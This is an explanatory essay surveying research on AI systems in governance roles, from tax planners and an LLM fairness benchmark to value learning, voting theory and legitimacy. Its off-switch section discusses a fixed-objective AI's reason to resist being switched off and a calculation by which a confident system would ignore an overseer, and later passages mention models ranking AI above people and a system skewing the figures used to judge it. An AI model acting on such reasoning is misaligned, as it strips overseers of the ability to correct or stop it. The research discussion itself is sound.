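Later planners have had different formulas. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a planner on problems that included tax policy and where to build public facilities. They criticise much research in this area for treating people as alike and ignoring traits such as their attitude to risk. Their planner infers people's hidden skills and preferences from how they behave, then predicts how they will respond to a policy. It collected more reward than rival methods and needed fewer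 trials to learn. They define social welfare as the sum of everyone's rewards, so a point of reward counts the same whoever gets it. Their planner and Salesforce's could therefore recommend different taxes for the same population, even if both worked perfectly.

### Twenty models hand out work

A language model can take on this kind of job without special training, because its users can describe the aim in words. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model played the mayor of a small town and was told to assign tasks to 12 team members fairly and efficiently. Members earned a commission for every task they received, even if they failed at it, so the researchers treated more tasks as more welfare.

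The team members were smaller language models, and the tasks were mathematics problems and factual questions. Shi and colleagues arranged the tasks into 63 sequences of 50. The same members tended to do well throughout a sequence, so the mayor could get better results by favouring them or share the work more equally, but could rarely do both. After each assignment, the mayor saw the results so far and how unequal the allocation had become.

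The benchmark's score is:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the computing. The Gini coefficient compares every member with every other:

Gini = Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| / (2n² × average)

Here xⱼ is the number of tasks that member j received and n is the number of members. Suppose four members share 20 tasks. If each gets 5, all the differences are zero, and so is the Gini. If one gets 14 and the others get 2 each, the differences add up to 72 and the Gini is 72 / 160 = 0.45. If one member gets all 20, the Gini is 0.75, the maximum for four members.

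Fairness in this benchmark is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. When some members share the work equally and the rest get none, fairness equals the fraction of members who get work. A fairness of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as an allocation in which six of the 12 members share all the work equally.

Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules that don't use a language model. The last column of the table below shows roughly what the scores would have been if the formula had multiplied by fairness twice.

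| Who chose | Fairness | Return | Score | Score with fairness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.46 | 35.8 |
| Rule: a few members with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.24 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.13 | 19.0 |
| Rule: at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.63 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 17.97 | 7.6 |
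| Rule: one of the six best returns | 0.534 | 34.3 | 17.01 | 9.8 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and a rule simple enough to follow with a tally sheet beat all 20. General ability didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chatbot ranking but came 19th in this test.

Shi and colleagues think the top chatbots relied too much on first impressions. At the start, the mayor saw each member's results on standard tests, and GPT-5-High tended to favour the members with the best results (a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324), although a member that tests well may also be expensive to run. A council's system could make a similar mistake if it gave grants to the charities with the most impressive applications and paid less attention to what they did with the money.

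The paper describes most of the models as strongly utilitarian because they put the group's output ahead of equality. This uses the word loosely, since a utilitarian would have a reason to spread the work around if each extra task benefited a member less than the one before. The results also don't show that the models deliberately traded equality for output. GPT-5-High shared the work very unequally, yet its return was only about a third higher than that of random choice, which looks more like poor judgement than a moral preference.

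### The formula behind the ranking

Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by return to stop models from scoring well by sacrificing one for the other. Yet a rule that chose only the members with the best returns outscored every model, even though it distributed work about as unequally as if nine of the 12 members had received none. Its return was high enough to make up for the inequality, because multiplication rules out a high score only when one of the quantities is close to zero.

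Counting fairness twice moves that rule from second place in the table to a tie for last, and random choice then beats the best model. There is no technical reason to prefer either version. GPT-5-High's last place therefore reflects one formula, and a council that cared more about output, or about the worst-off member, would need a different ranking. Other researchers have avoided choosing a formula by training a system on players' votes.

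The benchmark also leaves out most of what makes work matter to people. Its team members can't be poor, and they gain nothing from a commission. All 20 models date from 2025, and the newer ones their makers have since released might allocate tasks differently. But the top chatbots did poorly, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable model would do better.

### Threats and promises

Shi and colleagues then tried to change how ten of the models allocated tasks by adding to their instructions. In four separate versions, they promised rewards for equal distribution, threatened penalties for inequality, appealed to evidence and social norms, or presented fairness as valuable in itself.

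| Added to the instructions | Change in fairness | Change in return | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of rewards | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| Threat of penalties | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Appeal to evidence and norms | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

These are averages, and individual models varied a lot. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, but the promise of rewards made DeepSeek-V3.1 less fair. No model matched the tally-sheet rule's score under any kind of pressure.

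Threats work on software that has nothing to lose, possibly because the models learned from human writing, in which people usually respond to threats, and because a threat makes it very clear what the writer wants. Being able to steer a system with a sentence is useful for a council, but the council would also have to control who can write that sentence. The pressure in this experiment came from the operator's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a resident could get more money by putting a threat in an application form.

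Most models became less fair when Shi and colleagues limited them to a one-sentence explanation. DeepSeek-V3's fairness, for example, fell from 0.59 to about 0.45. The researchers concluded that models become more utilitarian when they think less. But Hunyuan-TurboS's return fell from about 69 to 47 under the same limit, so some models may just have been choosing less carefully.

### More free time on lower wages

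An objective with more parts can fail in much the same way. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a score for how well automation serves a whole country:

score = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

Agency depends on how many people have jobs, whether their wages reach a living wage, and how much of the time that automation frees goes to something worthwhile. Economic stability depends on income per person, inequality and employment. Wellbeing depends only on the hours people have for family and rest, so nobody reports how they feel. A full-time worker starts with about 7 hours a week for family and 8 for rest, not counting weekends. If automation frees 20 hours of work, and 7 of them go to family and 7 to rest, then:

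wellbeing = √(14/7 × 15/8) = 1.94

The formula therefore treats people with twice as much free time as roughly twice as well off.

Kandasamy simulated a country with three AI agents representing the government, industry and the population. The government limited automation, industry chose how fast to automate, and the population chose how to use the freed time. In one set of runs, the agents learned by trial and error to raise a score. With settings based on the United States, they ended up automating about 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week. Wellbeing rose from 1 to between 2.0 and 2.4, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75 because wages had dropped below the living wage. Economic stability stayed near 1.

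The agents that learned for themselves raised the total score to between 1.4 and 1.7. Agents that followed Kandasamy's equations automated far less and scored about 1.05 to 1.15. By the stated objective, the self-taught agents governed better, even though people in their country had plenty of free time but too little money to enjoy it.

Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. A separate limit is sensible, but this one may not fix the problem. In his equations, redistribution determines what happens to people's freed hours, while wages depend on how much work is automated and how much of the gain goes to owners. With his standard settings, wages fall below the living wage once automation passes about 11 hours a week, whatever the level of redistribution. With settings based on Canada, the recommended level of automation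 is about 20 hours a week, which would leave wages 28% lower than they are now. A wage floor would protect people more directly.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its results follow from assumptions about how automation affects pay. Kandasamy acknowledges, for example, that the model leaves out tools that make workers more capable and so might increase their agency. The model can't predict what an AI would do to a real economy.

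### A mayor in an epidemic

Some AI systems are given written instructions but no score to maximise. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) had OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million. The model was instructed to balance public health with the economy and to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. Each week for most of a simulated year, it received the latest number of cases and information from five earlier weeks, then chose how far to shut down businesses, from 0% to 100%.

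Like many real politicians during Covid-19, Jennifer tightened restrictions after cases had risen and relaxed them as cases fell. The strongest predictor of her decision each week was her decision the week before. She also imposed weaker restrictions when she remembered weeks with many cases, as if she had got used to high case numbers.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan then added a paragraph to the instructions that explained how infections multiply, how immunity slows them and how restrictions reduce them. Jennifer acted earlier, and total cases over the year fell by about a third. In another test, they averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model. Without the added paragraph, averaging increased cases by about a third in a world where people took no precautions of their own, but with it, averaging cut them by about half.

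It is surprising that averaging made things worse, since groups often judge better than individuals. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad decision among the ten can spoil the average, and the arithmetic of their epidemic shows how. At first, each infected person infects about two others, and a complete shutdown would cut transmission by 80%:

people infected by each case = 2 × (1 − 0.8 × shutdown level)

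The epidemic shrinks only if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, which requires a shutdown above 62.5%. If all ten copies choose 65%, each case leads to 0.96 new ones and the epidemic shrinks. If one of them chooses 0%, the average shutdown falls to 58.5%, each case leads to 1.06 new ones, and the epidemic grows, even though the other nine chose a shutdown large enough to shrink it.

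Fewer cases don't prove that Jennifer governed better, because her instructions also told her to protect the economy, and the study didn't measure economic harm. The evidence is stronger in the version where people became more cautious as cases rose. There the informed mayor had about a third fewer cases without much more restriction overall, mainly because she acted sooner. The paragraph that informed her may also have hinted at what to do, because it pointed out that stronger shutdowns mean fewer infections. Whoever wrote it had a large influence on policy. Real officials often get conflicting or wrong advice, and they have to work with late and incomplete case counts, whereas Jennifer's were always accurate.

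### A town where the money stopped moving

Testing a policy on simulated residents before trying it on real ones is useful only if the simulated residents respond realistically. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) filled a simulated town with 100 AI agents and tracked what happened to the money. They based the town on a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and in some cases ran shops. Despite the title, no AI governed the town, so the experiment only tests how AI agents behave as citizens.

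When the researchers at Karela Technologies raised the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level. Wages hardly changed, and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the items on sale. In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. After 13 simulated days, they still had 96.7% of the money. Studies of human households typically find that people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although those studies often cover months instead of days.

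A council that tested a cash grant on these agents would conclude, probably wrongly, that the money does nothing for local shops. The agents' thrift seems to reflect how the models behave in this set-up. The shop owners could have changed their prices but rarely tried. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model behind the agents with another, median wealth fell by 23% and every other outcome they compared changed too, whereas a real town's response to a grant wouldn't depend on the choice of model.

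The results also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75. Someone who stopped after two weeks could have concluded that poor residents had no chance of moving up.

### Simulated people and real people

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared AI agents with people more systematically, running 12 models through five well-known economic and social games. One was a public goods game. Four players each get 20 points a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People usually start by contributing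 about half their points, then give less as the rounds go on.

Eight of the 11 models with enough data also started by contributing about half. By the tenth and last round, none matched the human level, and seven were contributing more than in the first round. A much older kind of simulation, in which players follow a simple rule of giving when others give, reproduced the decline in human contributions well.

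In one version of the game, players could pay to take points away from others. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, this option raised contributions, presumably because people feared being punished for giving too little. Among the AI agents, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished anyone. If the town's system tested fines for dumping rubbish on agents like these, it might conclude that fines make people dump more.

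The agents were also sensitive to details that people would barely notice. In a game where two players choose whether to cooperate, Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in the instructions, and one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points. A policy simulation involves hundreds of such wording choices, and any of them could affect the result more than the policy does.

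Another problem is that models may be repeating the known results of the original experiments because their training data included descriptions of them. To check this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in a bargaining game so that players who rejected an offer received 40 points, which meant they should reject anything lower. Only one model consistently did, and it was the only one in the study trained specifically to reason. Another accepted every offer, even those of 10 points.

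Bin Tareaf used freely downloadable models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The largest was far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and larger models might resemble people more closely. He also cites research in which agents built from long interviews reproduced the survey answers of about a thousand people, but were worse at reproducing their behaviour in economic games. Simulated residents may therefore predict how people will answer a questionnaire better than how they will treat one another under a new policy. A council would learn more about whether fines reduce dumping by trying them on a few real streets.

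## Could an AI learn what people value instead of being told?

The systems that set taxes and shared out work in simulations all followed a formula or instructions that somebody had written, and their results depended heavily on the wording. The town's council could try to avoid writing an objective by using a system that starts with an uncertain estimate of what residents want and refines it using their choices, votes or judgements. Computer scientists call this value learning.

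### Starting without an objective

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles, originally from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for an AI that learns what people value. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

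The system begins with several guesses about what people value and a probability for each. Suppose it assigns equal probability to residents caring most about safety and caring most about convenience. It predicts that 80% of them will walk home by the lit road instead of a shorter, dark footpath if they care most about safety, and 40% if they care most about convenience. After observing one resident take the road, it should put the probability of safety at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. After three in a row, that probability rises to 89%. The system then chooses the action that does best on average across its guesses, or looks for more evidence first.

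*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning what people value as a game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't. Both get the same score, which depends on how well the human gets what she wants. The robot should satisfy her desires without adopting them, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some rather than want coffee itself. The shared score gives her a reason to teach the robot what she wants and gives the robot a reason to ask her.

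The best way to teach a robot what you value is not always to do what you would do without it. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Without the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was still doing this would guess that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less to her, but a robot that knows she is teaching will make 50 of each, worth 50. Residents could teach the town's system in this way only if they knew that it was watching and how it would interpret their actions.

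The game was very hard to solve except in small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also relaxes the assumption that the human behaves rationally.

### When it pays to ask

A system with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to stop it.

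Suppose the town's system is evaluating a plan to close the library to pay for repairs. It estimates that the plan would be worth 10 points to residents if its model of their values is right and −10 if it is wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0. A councillor who always judges correctly would approve the plan only if it was good, so asking her first means a bad plan would result in 0 instead of −10.

| System's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Councillor's error rate above which asking is worse |
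|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Asking is never worse than acting when the judge is perfect, but if she can make mistakes, the system in this example should ask only if she makes them less often than it does. Not asking is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But by the same calculation, a system that is 99% sure it is right should ignore a councillor who is right 95% of the time, even if its confidence is misplaced.

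Benavoli and colleagues tested systems that learn what people want, using 1,000 simulated people who each expressed 30 somewhat erratic preferences. Systems that kept track of their uncertainty about what a person wanted sometimes deferred to that person, while a system that kept only its single best guess never did. They also showed that if asking has any drawback, such as the time a council meeting takes, a system with no uncertainty will never ask, even when the human is always right. Uncertainty also offers less protection as the system learns, because thousands of observations can make it almost certain, whether or not it interpreted them correctly.

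### Wants and mistakes

The main difficulty is that people don't always act in ways that would get them what they want. Suppose a tenant in a damp flat keeps missing the deadline to apply for a repair grant. There are at least four possible explanations.

| What she wants | How she makes decisions |
|---|---|
| Repairs | Sensibly, but she forgets dates |
| To avoid having repairs | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |
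| Repairs, more than anything | By always doing what will prevent them |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour:

behaviour = planner(reward)

Any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns wants into actions. Watching the tenant for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because several can fit everything she will ever do. A system that picks the wrong one could, in the worst case, do her at least half as much harm as the most harmful system possible.

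Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this rule isn't enough to work out what people value from their behaviour. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to list all the ways people go wrong. Reversing that explanation, so that people want the opposite and act against their own wants, hardly changes its length. The result assumes that length is measured in a reasonable programming language.

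Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes value learning hopeless. People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from behaviour alone. For example, most people would assume that a tenant who misses a deadline and then bursts into tears has made a mistake. If engineers build in a few such "normative assumptions", the system might learn the rest of what people value from data. Language models have presumably picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, which is full of regrets and excuses.

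The system could also ask the tenant, which would usually settle the matter. But speech is behaviour too, so the system still has to assume that she knows what she wants and isn't just being polite. A system that can influence people might also change her answer before recording it.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a tenant spends her spare money on lottery tickets, the system has to treat this as either a preference to respect or an error to correct. The council wanted to avoid writing an objective, but it would still have to write a list of errors or let the engineers write one.

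### Three citizens and no winner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied one human with one robot, and left the study of groups with competing aims to later work. A town would have a further problem even if its AI system understood every resident perfectly. Suppose three citizens rank three aims for the council.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Security | Happiness | Liberty |
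| Second citizen | Happiness | Liberty | Security |
| Third citizen | Liberty | Security | Happiness |

Two of the three citizens prefer security to happiness, two prefer happiness to liberty, and two prefer liberty to security. Each citizen's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever aim the council adopts, two of the three citizens would prefer the same alternative.

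If the council votes on two aims at a time, the order of the votes decides the outcome. If it starts with security against happiness, security wins and then loses to liberty. If it starts with happiness against liberty, happiness wins and then loses to security. An AI that set the order could therefore choose the result without changing anyone's mind.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the group. The rule must produce a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. And the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those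 two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular person's preferences.

Most voting systems drop the last condition, but they do so in different ways and can produce different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

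| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff (remove the option with the fewest first places, then count again) | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
| Ranked pairs (find the majority cycle and drop its narrowest victory) | B |

All three rules are defensible, but each produces a different winner from the same ballots. Even if a system had an exact record of every voter's preferences, someone would still have to choose the rule.

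### More than rankings

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose the three citizens rate the aims from 0 to 10.

| | Security | Happiness | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second citizen | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third citizen | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 15 |

Happiness wins, mainly because the first citizen likes it almost as much as security. If he had rated it at 1 instead of 9, his ranking would be the same, but security would win by 16 points to 15. Arrow's rules would give the same result in both cases because they use only rankings.

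Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if ratings measure how strongly each person feels but can't be compared between people. It no longer follows once a rule can compare one person's gains or level of welfare with another's. If each of the third citizen's points stood for three times as much welfare as the others' points, liberty would win with 35. That would be an extreme difference, and research on how people use satisfaction scales suggests that comparisons between groups are often reasonable, though imperfect. Economists who reject all comparisons of welfare between people can't avoid Arrow's conclusion this way.

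The council might also avoid choosing a single winner. A lottery that gave each of the three aims an equal chance would be fair to the citizens in the cycle, and no other way of choosing would beat it in a majority vote on average. Few voters would want a lottery to set their town's priorities, but the council could instead divide its budget among the aims. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting rules that pick several options to reflect a range of views. The Swiss city of Aarau has adopted a fairer voting method. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that such methods produce more winners and represent more voters, although the research they summarise is Pournaras's own.

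### The voting rule inside a chatbot

AI developers already combine the preferences of many people when they use human feedback to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method, in its ideal form, ranks answers just as a voting rule called the Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The method therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. This may suit a chatbot, but most developers probably didn't think of themselves as choosing a voting rule.

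Adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner of a Borda count, which is a problem if the system writes its own options. Suppose 55 of 100 residents prefer a park to repairs and 45 prefer repairs, so the park wins. The system then adds a slightly worse version of the repairs, which everyone ranks just below the original. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the park gets 110 points and the original repairs get 145. The repairs now win, although 55 residents still prefer the park. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-copies, but engineers have to define how similar two options must be to count as copies.

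Halpern and colleagues report proofs that a reward model can also score one answer above another that everyone prefers, which no ordinary election would do. This can happen because the model has to score new answers as well as the ones people have compared, so it relies on features that many answers share.

Some of these problems come from asking each person too few questions. If each person makes only one comparison, a town where nobody cares and a town split between two camps with strong opposing views can both produce a 50-50 result. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to recover the pattern of preferences across the population. The system could then apply whatever rule the council chose, including one that gives priority to the worst off.

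People may also answer strategically, as they might with an official happiness index. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a response, two of whom give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3 but gives it a 0 to pull the average down from 5 to 4. Using the median would prevent this, since it would be 6 either way, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes. A council would also have to decide whose answers to collect. Past projects have often recruited people through websites for paid online tasks. Small children can't answer for themselves, so someone would have to represent them.

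### Values without a common scale

All these methods assume that people's values already exist to be discovered and that a system can compare them. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2021) rejects both assumptions in reply to Russell. She denies that there is a common unit for measuring, for example, the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn child. She also thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good.

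A small improvement can help show whether two options are equal in value. Suppose a resident can't decide between a park and a new library. If they were equal, adding one bench to the park should make her choose the park. If she still can't decide, they probably weren't equal. She might be unsure which is better, but Chang thinks hard choices would remain even if people knew everything about their values.

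Chang says that AI has no room for such choices, which is true of a system that gives everything a single score. But Benavoli and colleagues also analysed a robot that keeps a separate score for each value. Suppose it scores three budgets for safety and liberty. The first gets 8 and 3, the second 5 and 6, and the third 4 and 5. The robot can handle parity by rejecting only the third, which scores lower than the second on both values, and leaving the council to choose between the other two. With a million possible budgets and a dozen values, it might have to leave the council thousands to choose from.

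Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people sometimes create their values by choosing. Someone who takes a badly paid job in the theatre may not have valued art over money beforehand, but commits herself to art by taking the job. Similarly, a town that votes to keep its library through a hard winter is partly deciding what kind of town to be. A system that studied the residents the week before would have found no such commitment to learn, and if it made the decision for them, they would never make the commitment.

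In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. If only strength and consistency count, a preference for humiliating a neighbour is as good as any other. The researchers would instead have an AI system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Similarly, a town treasurer has a duty to keep honest accounts and treat applicants equally, rather than to satisfy the town's preferences as fully as possible.

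This would suit a council in some ways, because residents who disagree about the good life may still agree on what a treasurer should do. But they won't agree on everything, and when negotiation fails they will have to vote, which brings back the problem of choosing a voting rule.

### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried letting people's votes shape a policy directly. They used a version of the public goods game in which players started with unequal amounts of money and a rule determined how the fund was shared out. They compared three familiar rules. Suppose four players contribute 11 coins between them and the fund grows to 17.6.

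| Player | Starts with | Contributes | Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | By coins contributed (libertarian) | By fraction contributed (liberal egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, D does as well as anyone without contributing, and in the experiment contributions under this rule fell over time. The researchers then trained an AI to design a rule that players would vote for, using simulated players that imitated real ones. The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who held back their money. When real players tried it alongside rival rules, it won a majority of their votes.

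Nobody had to tell this system how much equality was worth, which is an advantage over the tax planners that multiplied equality by productivity. But its objective was to win votes, and a rule can win them by taking from a minority. If three out of four players are poor, they might vote for a rule that takes everything from the fourth. Players could also judge a rule only by a few rounds of a game for small sums, whereas people live with a tax for years.

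Koster and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a game about sustaining a shared resource. This time they trained the AI to maximise the players' total return, and it learned to give generously when resources were plentiful and to temporarily penalise people who gave too little back. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand. Players preferred that version. A council could likewise use AI to find a good policy, then adopt a simple version that residents can read and argue about.

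### Drafting what a group can agree on

Voting on fixed options doesn't let people suggest better ones. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to help groups do this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions should rest on free and reasoned discussion.

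Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. The system therefore uses both value learning and social choice, but people see the result and can object before anyone acts on it.

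More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided after the process. The successful statements took account of dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. The preference was modest, and the mediators were participants, not professionals. But the machine could mediate for hundreds of groups at once, which would be expensive with people.

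A statement that everyone accepts may still be vague. Residents who want lower taxes and residents who want better services could all agree that the council should "spend wisely", but that wouldn't help the council set a budget. The machine also worked from what people wrote, so it could produce an agreement based on a factual error they shared. It seems most useful before a decision, for finding out where residents really disagree.

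### The values a model already has

A language model used to learn residents' values may already have values of its own. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were consistent. Larger models were more consistent, enough that a single scale of value described their choices fairly well. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that the value of a human life depended on the country the person came from, and some models' choices ranked AI systems above some people.

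Nobody had asked for these values, and a council that used such a model to interpret what its residents want might adopt them without noticing. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may not show how it would act. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading language models' preferences were unstable when the questions were presented differently. A model forced to choose between two lives can look prejudiced even if it would have called them equal given the option. Consistent choices would make a model predictable, but they wouldn't show that it cares about anything.

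Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a model better values by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played the citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside its training. A real assembly would have let residents argue before the model learned from them.

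## If an AI produced good outcomes, would it have the right to govern?

Suppose the town's AI system works, whether the council gave it an objective or it learned one from residents' votes. Over ten years, average life satisfaction rises from 6.7 to 7.4, and the 100 poorer residents gain the most. Evidence from doctors and crime figures supports these survey results, and auditors find no sign that the system manipulated anyone. The council then proposes to give it the final say over the budget. Critics of happiness policy complain that it assumes a benevolent dictator. Even if the system seems to be one, residents can still ask why it should decide for them.

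Whether an AI would have the right to govern is a question about legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions only by its results. Pure proceduralists judge the process, for example by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute. Mixed theories count both. Danaher prefers a mixed theory, because caring only about results could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and caring only about the process could justify a respectful procedure that clearly leads to bad decisions.

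### Following someone who knows better

An argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz seems to favour the system. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that authority exists to serve the people under it. Someone has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following their instructions than by relying on her own judgement. A mother, for instance, already has a reason not to give her children dirty water. If the water board judges correctly whether the water is safe on 95 days out of 100, and she would judge correctly on 70, she should follow the board. She should also stop second-guessing it, because if she obeys only when she agrees, she does what she would have done anyway and is right on only 70 days.

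Authority of this kind varies by person and by subject. A chemist who tests her own water may not need to obey the board about it, and the board's skill with water gives it no authority over schools. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. The town's system might therefore have authority over the order of road repairs but not over whether the town keeps its library.

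Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, because residents would only have to check its record, not follow its reasoning. But to judge that record, they need to know what would have happened without the AI. If similar towns with no AI rose from 6.7 to 7.2 over the same ten years, the system probably accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.7 points. A much more capable system might change the town so thoroughly that no fair comparison remained, and might also influence the figures residents used to judge it.

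### Competence as a right

The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the harm that incompetent rulers do. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that citizens can fairly object to an ignorant electorate, just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. He defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In one version he discusses, which seems suited to a computer, officials would survey citizens' preferences, circumstances and political knowledge, estimate what the public would want if everyone were well informed, and then do it.

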